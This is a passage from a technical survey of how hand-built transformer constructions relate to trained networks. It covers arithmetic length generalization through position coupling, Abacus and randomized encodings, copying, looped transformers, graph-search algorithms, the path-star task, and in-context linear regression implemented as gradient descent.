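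Evidence also conflicts on matching brackets with limited nesting, a task that counts as easy under C-RASP. Henry and colleagues cite the experiments of Yang, Veseli and colleagues as evidence that transformers generalize on it, but the transformers in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments failed to. Altabaa and colleagues tested inputs up to eight times as long as the longest training input, whereas the strings in the length tests that Yang, Veseli and colleagues describe were at most three times as long as those in training. A network could pass the shorter test with a rule that is only approximately right.

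## Input formats and positional encodings taken from constructions

A construction can show which step of a task is hard for a transformer. If every known program for the task needs that step, a designer can change the input to make the step unnecessary, then train again. Hattie Zhou and colleagues tried this on addition in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, after finding no short RASP-L program for it.

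### Reversed digits and index hints

Ordinary addition causes two problems in RASP-L. Carries travel from the lowest digit to the highest, but people write the highest digit first, so the first digit of the answer can depend on every column. The program must also find the two digits in each column, which requires arithmetic on positions, and RASP-L does not allow this.

Writing the answer backwards solves the first problem, and index hints solve the second. Index hints are labels in front of the digits, with the same label for every digit in a column. The table shows what the network needs in order to write the hundreds digit of 653 + 49 = 702:

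| Format | Text | Digits to add | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 653+049=702 | Found by position | Traced through 5 + 4 and 3 + 9 |
| Hinted | a6b5c3+a0b4c9=a7b0c2 | Found after each "a" | Traced through 5 + 4 and 3 + 9 |
| Reversed | 653+049=207 | Found by position | From 5, 4 and the 0 just written |
| Reversed and hinted | a6b5c3+a0b4c9=c2b0a7 | Found after each "a" | From 5, 4 and the 0 just written |

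In 2023, experiments by Lee and colleagues showed that reversing the digits makes addition easier to learn. Reversed addition also has a shorter RASP-L program, which was later given as a reason. Index hints came from writing RASP-L programs, as a way to avoid the index arithmetic that the language forbids.

Zhou and colleagues tested both hinted formats on sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619. With reversed answers, most networks got such 50-digit sums right once their training included sums of more than 40 digits. With answers in the usual order, none did, although these networks generalized to longer random sums. Random sums rarely contain long chains, so a network can do well on them with a rule that checks only a few columns. When the researchers made all chain lengths equally common in training, networks also learned to handle long chains with answers in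 the usual order.

Hints double the length of the text, which can quadruple training time and memory, and the network has to output the hints as well as the digits in its answer.

### Position coupling

*Position Coupling* puts the same information into the positional encoding. Cho, Cha and colleagues give digits in the same column the same position number. They pad the shorter number with zeros and reverse the answer, so 653 + 49 becomes:

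| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The numbering starts from a random value (6 here) in each training example, so short sums can train the vectors for every position number, including those used only for long sums at test time.

Cho and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that adds numbers in this format. Suppose it has just written the 0 at position number 7 and must write the 7 next:

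1. The first head attends to earlier tokens whose position number is one lower, 6. These are the digits 6 and 0, which add up to 6.
2. The second head attends to tokens with the current number, 7. These are 5, 4 and the 0 just written.
3. The MLP layer computes 5 + 4 − 0 = 9. A result of 9 or 10 means that this column produced a carry, so the next digit is 6 + 1 = 7.

This is the same carry test as in N8python's hand-set adder. Both heads also attend to a start token with value 0, so in the middle of a sum the first head always averages three tokens and the second always averages four. Multiplying these averages by 3 and 4, respectively, recovers the totals.

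The heads find the right tokens by comparing position numbers written in binary with the digits +1 and −1, as in the looped computer of Giannou and colleagues. With vectors of d entries, the network can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits

so 37 entries are enough for 1,022 digits. The attention weights must also grow slowly with length, and the construction leaves out layer normalization.

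The paper presents the construction after the experiments, to explain why the method works. For the experiments, the researchers trained one-layer networks with four heads, eight times for each range of lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Digits in training | Longest sums with median accuracy above 95% |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 70 |
| 1–20 | 135 |
| 1–30 | 200 (the longest tested) |
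| 1–40 | 200 (the longest tested) |

Another model, trained on up to 160 digits, did well on sums of up to 500 digits. For comparison, networks trained on 1–30 digits with index hints, in the researchers' own implementation, reached at most 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more. Networks without coupling or hints did even worse.

These figures need some caution because the researchers kept the version of the network from each training run that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so long examples influenced which network they tested, though not its training. The test sums were also random, and only about 1 in 50 random 200-digit sums has four neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. Long chains of carries should matter less here than in the usual order, because the constructed rule looks back only one column. But random sums can't show whether the trained networks follow that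 rule.

Attention patterns suggest that trained networks may add numbers the way the construction does. In a two-head network trained on sums of up to five digits, one head attended mainly to the two digits to be added and the other to the three tokens from which the carry can be computed, as in the construction. The researchers compared only attention, not the MLP layer, and this network was smaller and trained on shorter sums than the networks in the length tests.

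One-layer networks also needed zero-padding and reversed digits to generalize well. Six-layer networks did better than one-layer networks when the input lacked these features, but slightly worse when it had them. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks learn shortcuts that work only at lengths seen in training.

A second construction, which has two layers, fits the results for multiplying a long number by a two-digit one. Trained one-layer networks failed even at the lengths they trained on, while those with two or more layers generalized. The researchers believe two layers are necessary, but this doesn't prove it.

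### Aligning digits without a construction

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits within each number, starting from the ones digit, so digits in the same column again share a position. McLeish and colleagues write all numbers backwards, without zero-padding. The idea came from experiments and from the way people line up columns on paper, not from a construction.

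Networks with 16 layers, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Abacus embeddings alone gave an average accuracy of 92.9% on sums larger than those in training, with up to 100 digits per number. Feeding the input into every layer and reusing some layers raised the average to 99.1%. Eight layers run twice made half as many errors as 16 separate layers.

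During training, the numbering starts at a random value from 1 to 100. With 20-digit numbers, this trains roughly 120 position vectors, and the networks can't use positions beyond those. Adding longer numbers requires a wider range of starting values.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, assumed less about the task. Position 300 is new to a network trained only on positions 1 to 40, whatever algorithm it has learned, so they gave each training sequence a random increasing set of positions between 1 and 2,048. The tokens of a four-token string might get positions 12, 340, 345 and 1,900. This preserves the order of the tokens but not the distances between them.

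Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Averaged over 15 tasks, random positions raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. The table shows some results for encodings based on relative distance, where guessing gives 50%:

| Task | Ordinary positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate a string | 51.7% | 75.1% |
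| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% |

Parity hardly improved, which makes sense because the order of the bits doesn't affect the answer. Addition improved much less than with position coupling, which also marks which digits belong together. These experiments weren't based on a construction either.

### An encoding designed for copying

For copying, the construction came first. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a two-layer transformer that searches the input for the last n tokens it has written and copies the token that follows them there. If n = 3 and it has just written "cab", it looks for "cab" in the input.

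The first layer has to combine nearby tokens into a representation that identifies them, and the second has to search the whole input for a match. ALiBi's gradual penalty on distance is not ideal for either job. Jelassi and colleagues therefore defined Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads attend only to the last few tokens and others attend to the whole input with no positional signal.

The method fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the input. For random strings of L letters from an alphabet of D, the chance of this is below

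L² / Dⁿ

With 26 letters and n = 5, this limit is 0.02% for 50 letters and 8% for 1,000.

Networks trained with Hard-ALiBi on strings of up to 50 tokens copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. Networks with ordinary ALiBi or no positional encoding did worse, and those with rotary encoding did worst.

To test whether the trained network used the constructed method, the researchers inserted repeated runs of tokens into the input. Repeats of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy fell when the repeats had five or more. The network therefore seems to look up roughly the last five tokens. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than accuracy alone, because it tests for the one weakness the construction predicts.

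Two symbols can form only 32 different runs of five, so every two-symbol string of 37 or more tokens repeats one. A network that looks up five tokens can't reliably copy such strings. Two-symbol strings are also the ones that Zhou and colleagues' networks failed to copy at new lengths. Position coupling avoids this problem by marking which input token matches which output token. After training on strings of 1 to 40 digits, with repeats allowed, a one-layer network with coupled positions copied and reversed strings of up to 300 digits almost perfectly.

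### Scratchpads that follow a program

Reformatting the input doesn't help with parity, because the difficulty is a loop whose length depends on the input. A scratchpad that holds the running parity removes the loop.

Zhou and colleagues combined this with index hints. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the text is

a0b0c1d1e0 > + c − d +

The network first writes "+" for even parity. For each 1 in turn, it then writes that bit's label and the new parity, using "−" for odd. The labels mark its place in the input, and the last sign is the answer. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were perfect on 50 bits, as were all those trained on up to 40.

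A scratchpad helps only if the network can easily compute its contents, and steps that look helpful to people can make a task harder for a transformer. A short program can already find the most frequent token, for example. Adding a scratchpad for this task that required sorting the tokens slowed training and made the final answers on longer inputs less accurate. A version without sorting had a similar effect.

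*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou et al., 2024) proposes extending the same approach to any algorithm by having the scratchpad record each step of a Turing machine. Each step changes the tape only near the head, so the network mostly copies the previous version of the tape.

### Training a loop

A network can also repeat a step internally. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du et al., 2024) defines a class of tasks that a single RASP-L program can solve by running T(n) times on an input of length n. Parity, copying and binary addition are in this class.

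For addition, each pass adds the two numbers without carrying and works out the carries separately. The next pass adds those carries in. This is 3 + 1 in binary:

| Pass | Sum without carries | Carries, moved one place left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The result is 100 in binary, or 4. A causal mask lets information move only to the right, so the actual program shifts the partial sum right instead of shifting the carries left. It takes n + 1 passes for n-digit numbers.

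Fan and colleagues trained a transformer block with no positional encoding and ran it more times on longer inputs. The training data contained the answers and the number of passes, but no intermediate results. The same block had to solve five-bit problems in five passes and six-bit problems in six, and this requirement favours a step that works equally well at every pass.

After training on problems of up to about 20 digits, the looped network was nearly perfect at parity beyond 40 bits, and at addition and copying at lengths 10 beyond those in training, where ordinary networks failed. Ordinary networks improved on some tasks when given extra "pause" tokens, which allow more computation, or when one block was repeated a fixed 20 times, but they still did worse than the looped network. Feeding in the original input again at every pass generally helped, especially for addition.

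By contrast, training didn't find the repeating parity program in Shaw and colleagues' 40-layer networks, which always ran every layer. Matching the number of passes to the input may explain the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

The network also needs to stop at the right time. In the main tests, the researchers set the number of passes. They also tried stopping when the network's confidence was highest, which worked well when they averaged confidence over all test inputs of the same length. Using the confidence for each input separately worked almost as well on addition, copying, multiplication and removing duplicates, because the answer stayed correct for some passes after the network had finished, but it was less reliable on parity and on counting 1s in binary. *Position as Probability* (2025) reports that the looped network's accuracy on addition falls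 to zero with fewer or more passes than the set number, which conflicts with Fan and colleagues' results.

The evidence comes from accuracy and loss after each pass. It suggests that the network learned a reusable step, but does not show whether that step is the one in the program.

### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

Position coupling marks which digits belong together, a parity scratchpad specifies what to remember, and looped training sets how many steps to take. The results show that gradient descent can often find the rest of the algorithm when these parts are supplied, but the controls suggest that it usually doesn't find the supplied parts itself. For example, one-layer networks without coupled positions had trouble learning addition even at the lengths they trained on.

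Some of these successes also depend heavily on the random seed. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined index hints with FIRE, an encoding based on the distances between tokens, and trained networks on sums of up to 40 digits. Their best network was about 99% accurate on 100-digit sums, but McLeish and colleagues note that results ranged across seeds from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. *Position as Probability* reports 0% accuracy at 100 digits with rotary encoding instead of FIRE.

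Headline figures are hard to compare because papers summarize their runs differently. Cho and colleagues report the median of eight runs and McLeish and colleagues the average of three, while Ruoss and colleagues report the best of 30 combinations of seed and learning rate. A method that works only once in 30 runs would look good if the best result were reported, but the median would show that it usually fails.

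An encoding that suits one task can hurt another. When McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of numbers, Abacus embeddings were more accurate than FIRE on longer numbers (69% versus 55%) but less accurate on longer lists (10% versus 21%). Using both together recovered most of the loss.

### Do these methods help language models?

A language model can't use position coupling until the corresponding tokens in a text have been identified. That is easy for a sum in a fixed format, but Cho and colleagues leave ordinary language as an open problem. Abacus embeddings apply only to digits, so a model could use another encoding for everything else. McLeish and colleagues found that combining Abacus embeddings with rotary encoding, which many language models use, improved addition on longer numbers, but they didn't test ordinary text.

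Random positions are easier to transfer because they don't depend on the task. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws positions from a continuous range instead of a list of whole numbers, and its method works with sinusoidal encodings, rotary encodings and ALiBi. The paper reports better results on length generalization tasks and on commonsense questions that the model answers without examples. These results are more relevant to language models than another result on addition would be, but the method takes little from a construction.

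The copying construction suggests that pretrained transformers should copy long strings better than models with a fixed-size memory, though this prediction doesn't concern Hard-ALiBi. A transformer can look back at its whole input, while a fixed-size memory can't reproduce a string that holds more information than it can store. Jelassi and colleagues tested pretrained Pythia transformers and Mamba models, which have a fixed-size memory, on copying passages of ordinary text. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did much better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models are generally slightly better at predicting text. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, made both kinds of model copy less accurately, but the effect was larger for Mamba. On shuffled passages of 300 tokens, even the largest Mamba model made no perfect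 copies.

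## Graph search: compiled and learned versions of the same algorithm

The addition contest included few comparisons of constructed and trained weights in the same architecture. Saldyt and Kambhampati made such a comparison for graph algorithms. They trained networks on breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford, and wrote compiled programs for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a start node, reaching nearer nodes before farther ones. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up to the last untried branch. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest path from a start node to every other node when edges have lengths.

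### Attention along the edges of a graph

Their networks are graph attention networks, which keep a vector at every node of a graph, much as a transformer keeps one at every token position. In each pass, every node attends to other nodes, and the network repeats the pass with the same weights, like a looped transformer. The score between nodes i and j is

score = ω · σ(a_i + b_j + e_ij + g) + 10⁹ · (A_ij − 1)

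Here a_i and b_j come from the two nodes' vectors, e_ij from the edge between them, and g from information about the whole graph. The function σ is a variant of ReLU, and ω is a learned vector. A_ij is 1 if an edge connects the nodes and 0 if not. The last term therefore subtracts a billion from the score of every non-neighbour, so softmax gives those nodes no weight.

Without that term, every node could attend to every other, as in a transformer without a mask, which attends over a complete graph. A causal mask limits each token's edges to itself and all earlier tokens. The two architectures also compute scores differently, and a transformer has to read a graph's edges from its input tokens, so results for one may not carry over to the other.

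### Bellman-Ford in four numbers

The compiled Bellman-Ford network stores four numbers at each node: its distance from the start, a flag for whether the search has reached it, the identity of the previous node on its path, and its own identity. In each pass, a node takes the distance of each neighbour that the search has already reached and adds the length of the connecting edge. Attention selects the smallest total because the scores are the totals multiplied by a large negative number. The node then stores that total and the identity of the neighbour that gave it.

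Suppose edges of length 1 connect A to B and B to C, and an edge of length 3 connects A to C. The search starts at A, and the identities are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The entries below are in the order distance, flag, previous node, own identity:

| Node | Start | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0, 0.33 |
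| C | 0, 0, 0.67, 0.67 | 3, 1, 0, 0.67 | 2, 1, 0.33, 0.67 |

In the second pass, C compares a total of 3 through A with a total of 2 through B, and switches to B. To turn C's 0.33 back into a node, the output layer multiplies its difference from each identity by −1,000 and applies softmax. B scores 0 and the others score about −330. (One line of the published program adds the edge to the node's own distance instead of the neighbour's, which would give C a distance of 4. The selection rule in the same program uses the neighbour's distance, so this is probably a typo.)

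The program for breadth-first search leaves out the distance and selects the reached neighbour with the lowest identity. About 500 parameters are enough for either algorithm.

Compiling also exposed a weakness in the architecture. Ordinary graph attention uses edge lengths to compute attention scores but not values, so the network has no natural way to add up the length of a path. Saldyt and Kambhampati added a connection from the edges to the node vectors. They also added a table of biases, one for each pair of nodes, which makes it easier for a node to keep its state by default but ties the network to one graph size.

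### Right answers and the same steps

Saldyt and Kambhampati call a learned algorithm effective if it gives the right answers, and faithful if it gets them by the same intermediate steps as the original algorithm. They measured faithfulness by how well the network predicted the algorithm's execution trace and how well its attention matched the algorithm's selections.

The training data also included traces. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019) had already trained networks this way, for example by having them predict each node's distance and previous node after every pass of Bellman-Ford. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested on larger ones, with at least 128 runs for the standard setting.

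| Algorithm | Training | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Standard traces | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| Breadth-first | Traces that add one neighbour at a time | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Breadth-first | No traces | 98.7% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | Standard traces | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| Bellman-Ford | Standard traces, edge connection added | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | No traces | 90.1% | 91.8% |
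| Depth-first | Standard traces | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Depth-first | Simplified traces | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| Depth-first | No traces | 16.5% | 20.6% |

At the sizes used in training, accuracy was about 99% even for depth-first search. As with parity, the failure is in generalizing to larger inputs.

The networks performed breadth-first search effectively but not faithfully. They predicted the trace well only in the early passes, and their attention resembled the algorithm's slightly at first and then diverged. Bellman-Ford showed the same pattern. Across runs, accuracy and faithfulness showed no strong relationship.

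Both measures could miss a network that implements the algorithm faithfully. A separate output layer produces the trace predictions, so a network might track which nodes the search has reached and still predict the trace incorrectly, a possibility the paper raises. The attention measure assumes one way of dividing the work between attention and the other layers, and a network could divide it differently.

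All three algorithms were also more accurate on average without traces. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments, training on traces worked for one program, but the compiler had already set the attention weights.

Training can find Bellman-Ford's actual steps in a more favourable architecture. *MINAR* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits in graph networks and tests it on a two-layer network. Each node in this network takes the minimum over its neighbours' messages, an operation that an attention network has to approximate with softmax. After training with a penalty on large weights, the network contained a circuit for two steps of Bellman-Ford. When trained on breadth-first search at the same time, the network computed that task's answer from the shortest-path distances instead of learning a separate search.

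### Training from compiled weights

Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained networks of the same tiny size as the compiled ones, from 1,024 random starting points, but none became perfect. Networks trained on Bellman-Ford averaged 39%, with a best run of 59%, and the changes to the architecture raised these figures to 74% and 89%. Those trained on breadth-first search averaged 82%, with a best run of 99.6%.

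They then continued training the graph networks from their compiled weights, as Bates had proposed for compiled Turing machines. Accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 81% in one set of runs and 82% in another. The results varied widely with the order of the training data (the standard deviation was about 15 percentage points), and at least one run stayed at 100%.

Training can therefore move away from a perfect solution even when it starts there. The loss rises more steeply around the compiled weights than around the learned ones, so noise from training on small batches can increase it more. The researchers suspect the rise is steeper because the compiler stores each variable as a single number, which the network must handle precisely. A compiler that spread each variable over many entries might produce more stable weights, but they didn't test one.

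### Does training favour parallel algorithms?

Saldyt and Kambhampati's main hypothesis is that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms in NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in parallel in time that grows like a power of log n. Breadth-first search is in NC, but depth-first search probably isn't, because each move depends on which nodes earlier moves have visited.

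Two rows in the table test other explanations for the difference. Depth-first traces are longer, so the researchers lengthened breadth-first traces by adding one neighbour at a time, and accuracy stayed at 92.9%. Depth-first traces are also more complicated, because they include visiting times and a stack of unfinished nodes. Reducing them to the kind of information in breadth-first traces left accuracy at 11.7%.

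These controls make trace length and complexity unlikely explanations, but the architecture may still be poorly suited to depth-first search. A graph attention network updates every node in every pass, while depth-first search needs almost all nodes to stay unchanged. The algorithm also needs a stack that belongs to the whole graph rather than to any one node. Without a compiled depth-first network, the experiment also doesn't show that the architecture can run the algorithm at every size.

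Being in NC can't be enough to make a problem easy to learn, since parity and addition are both in NC and models trained on them in the ordinary way usually fail at longer lengths. Saldyt and Kambhampati count ALTA's Sum + Modulo program as parallel and its sequential program as not, but NC classifies problems, so it can't distinguish two programs that both compute parity. A more defensible version of the hypothesis is that training favors shallow algorithms when several fit the data.

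Sequential algorithms can also be learned. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a graph network can learn to run depth-first search exactly on graphs with a limited number of edges per node. The number of bits in the node identities sets the maximum graph size. The proof assumes a specific architecture and training data built for each algorithm, so it doesn't conflict with the failures of ordinary training.

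### The path-star task

Transformers can fail at a much simpler search, the path-finding task that Frydenlund studied. In this path-star task, D arms extend from a start node, and each arm has M nodes, counting the start. The network receives a shuffled list of edges, the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm. In this example, D is 3 and M is 4:

- Edges: 10–6, 4–9, 2–7, 5–10, 4–8, 1–3, 8–2, 9–1, 4–5
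- Start and target: 4 and 7
- Answer: 4, 8, 2, 7

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives RASP programs that solve the path-star task. One works backwards from the target. If the target is 7, it finds the edge 2–7 and copies the 2, then finds 8–2 and copies the 8, which is next to the start. Each step takes at least one layer, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the path length M. Another program joins paths of one edge into paths of two, then four. This doubles the distance covered at each step, so it needs only about log M steps.

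These programs let information move in both directions through the input. For language models, which have a causal mask, Frydenlund wrote a longer program with separate rules for when the next edge comes earlier in the list and when it comes later. All of these programs work only if the arm length is known, and they use position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Mamba model, and all of them picked an arm at random, even when the graphs had two arms of five nodes and the test graphs were the same size as the training graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) also reports accuracy no better than chance across several graph sizes.

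Standard training rewards the network for looking up single edges. For example, once it has seen node 8, it can use the edge 8–2 to predict node 2. It can also copy the first and last nodes from the question, so in an arm of five nodes, only the second answer token rewards it for searching. Writing the arm backwards makes every step a lookup, and networks learn this version of the task every time.

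However, the lookup doesn't directly prevent the network from learning to search. When Frydenlund asked for only the node after the start, which leaves nothing to look up, all the runs still failed. The target alone seems to give the network too little to learn from. When each arm's edges stayed together and the question came first, all 11 runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. The right node is then always a fixed number of places before the target, so a program with a constant number of layers is enough.

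### What made the search learnable

Frydenlund (2025) kept the shuffled edges and the causal mask but changed the supervision. Standard training failed in all 40 runs. The table shows how many of five runs reached at least 95% accuracy on graphs with three arms, where guessing gives 33%. A dash means there was no test.

| Change in training | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 9 | M = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
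| None | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Hide or replace some earlier answer nodes | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rank all the remaining nodes of the arm at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Use a random node of the arm as the target | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Train mostly on branching trees | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix arms of up to M nodes | 5 | 1 | 1 | – |

(In the last row, the test graphs also had mixed lengths.)

Frydenlund argues that each change makes the network practise shorter versions of the same search. Finding the 8 takes two steps back from the target. If the 8 is hidden, finding the 2 takes only one step, and if the question names 2 as the target, finding the 8 also takes only one. Blocking the lookup shortcut isn't necessary, because networks also learned the task with random targets and mixed lengths, which leave the shortcut fully available.

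Choosing between arms may not be the hard part either. In another experiment, the network first had to list the two end nodes of every arm. It learned to list all the nodes at one end in the right order but usually couldn't match them to the nodes at the other end, even though matching them only requires following edges. The network learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the original failure as a sign that next-token prediction might be unable to teach planning. Frydenlund's results refute this for small graphs, because every change in the table except the ranking loss keeps next-token prediction. Methods that depart further from next-token prediction also work. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success from predicting several tokens at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports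 close to 100% on every path-star graph it tested, after training the network to predict its own future internal state.

Small details of the set-up can make a successful method appear to fail. Random targets worked in 16 of 20 runs with five-node arms when the question came first, every training example was new and there were no spare node names. In the original set-up they worked in only 3 of 20, and another group that tried the idea reported failure. Larger graphs remain a problem for all of Frydenlund's methods, and the experiments don't show why practice on shorter searches is necessary.

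The doubling program is a shallow parallel algorithm, yet standard training also missed it on the path-star task, which suggests that the existence of such an algorithm is not enough for learning. The networks that succeeded may well use a parallel algorithm, though. The successful networks trained with the ranking loss had nine layers, and in an arm of 12 nodes, ten edges separate the target from the node after the start. Stepping back one edge per layer would take ten layers, so these networks must do part of the search in parallel, perhaps by doubling or by working from both ends. Sanford and colleagues had found earlier that transformers can learn the doubling algorithm on a related task.

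## In-context regression: a construction that training reaches

When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training their compiled graph networks, the weights drifted away from a perfect solution. For in-context linear regression, however, training from small random weights reaches the hand-constructed ones, at least in very small networks.

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the network's weights. In the regression version, the prompt lists pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) that all follow one hidden linear rule, y = w·x. The network then gets a new x and has to predict its y. Every prompt has a different w, so the network can't memorise the rule and needs a method for finding it.

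### One layer, one step of gradient descent

One possible method is gradient descent itself, run inside the network on the pairs in the prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed a single attention layer that does this. Suppose we start from w = 0 and want to reduce the squared error on the pairs:

L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

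At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/N) Σ y_i x_i. One step with learning rate η therefore gives w₁ = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for a new input x is

w₁·x = (η/N) · Σ y_i (x_i·x)

This has the form of attention. The dot product x_i·x is the score between a key and a query, and y_i is the value. Softmax would distort the scores, so the construction uses linear attention, which multiplies each value by its raw score.

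Each token holds a whole pair, and the last token holds the new x with a 0 in place of y. The key and query matrices copy x and erase y. The value matrix copies −y, and the output matrix multiplies by η/N. The layer then changes the y entry of every token:

y_j ← y_j − w₁·x_j

Each example now holds the part of its y that the first step failed to explain. The last token holds the prediction with its sign reversed, which the output layer flips. A second copy of the layer performs a second step, because it works on the leftover errors. (Only the examples supply keys and values.)

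For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow y = 2x. With a new input of 3 and η = 0.3, the last token's scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the first prediction is (0.3 / 2) × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 4.5.

| | First pair (x = 1) | Second pair (x = 2) | New input (x = 3) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y entry at the start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After two layers | 0.125 | 0.25 | −5.625 | 5.625 |

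The right answer is 6. In one dimension, the first step recovers a fraction of w equal to η times the average of x², here 0.3 × 2.5 = 75%. That average varies from prompt to prompt while η is fixed in the weights, so one step can't recover w exactly on every prompt.

### Comparing trained weights with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs and ten-dimensional inputs. They also took the constructed layer, tuned only its learning rate, and compared the two layers on 10,000 new prompts.

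The predictions were nearly identical, and so were the sensitivities, which measure how much the prediction changes when each entry of the new x changes. For a linear predictor, the sensitivities are exactly the w that the network has inferred from the prompt, so comparing them is a more detailed test than comparing single answers.

The researchers then compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Doubling the combined key-query matrix and halving the combined value-output matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged, so they first rescaled the trained layer to remove differences of this kind. The two sets of matrices then looked the same by eye. They also averaged the two sets of weights, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both originals. Averaging two networks that work differently would normally produce a network that performs much worse than either.

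The two layers also failed in the same way. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the input range beyond the one used in training, the errors of both layers rose together. Both diverged when they applied each layer up to 50 times in a row, but both steadily reduced the loss when they scaled every update down to 75% of its size.

The trained network and the construction agree much more closely here than for sorting or graph search, but the architecture allows few alternatives. With no softmax and no MLP layer, two networks that compute the same function must have the same relevant weights, up to rescaling. A trained network that computes the same function as the construction therefore almost certainly uses the same mechanism, an inference that doesn't hold for larger transformers.

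The agreement is less exact in deeper networks. Trained networks with several linear layers outperform the same number of plain gradient steps and match a variant called GD++, in which each layer also shrinks the inputs along the directions where they vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. For one layer applied twice, averaging the trained and constructed weights still worked. For five separate layers, the researchers had to tune ten numbers to match the outputs, and averaging worked only for some random seeds.

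The token format also matters, because a network that receives x and y as separate tokens first has to bring them together. A trained two-layer network did as well as one gradient step, not two. Just before its loss dropped, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The researchers concluded that the first layer copies and the second does the regression. This worked only with softmax in the first layer.

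### The construction minimises the loss

Two groups proved that for one linear attention layer, the construction is the best possible setting of the weights. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution. They first rewrote the training loss as

constant + average squared distance between the network's inferred w and the ridge regression solution

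Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, is the best predictor here. Computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which one linear attention layer can't do because it only adds and multiplies. Gaussian inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, so the layer's best approximation is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, which is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero.

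Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the best step when the inputs vary more in some directions than others. For n pairs, and variance λ_i in direction i, the step size in that direction is

1 / [ (n + 1)λ_i/n + (λ_1 + … + λ_d)/n ]

The layer takes smaller steps in directions with more variance, which is called preconditioning. If every variance is 1, the formula becomes n/(n + d + 1), which is about 0.65 for 20 pairs (n = 20) with ten-dimensional inputs (d = 10).

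Gradient descent can stop somewhere other than the optimal weights because the training loss isn't convex. The simplest example is a layer whose weights are all zero. Its prediction is a product of value weights and key-query weights, so a small change to either factor alone leaves the prediction at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and training that starts there never moves. The proofs are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues show that several preconditioned steps correspond to a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, but they don't show in general that this point is a minimum. Their three-layer experiments did end near such a point, with a loss close to zero.

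### Proofs that training gets there

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proved that training one linear layer by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the global minimum. The final weights match the construction of von Oswald and colleagues except for the learning rate, which training sets to the optimal value above.

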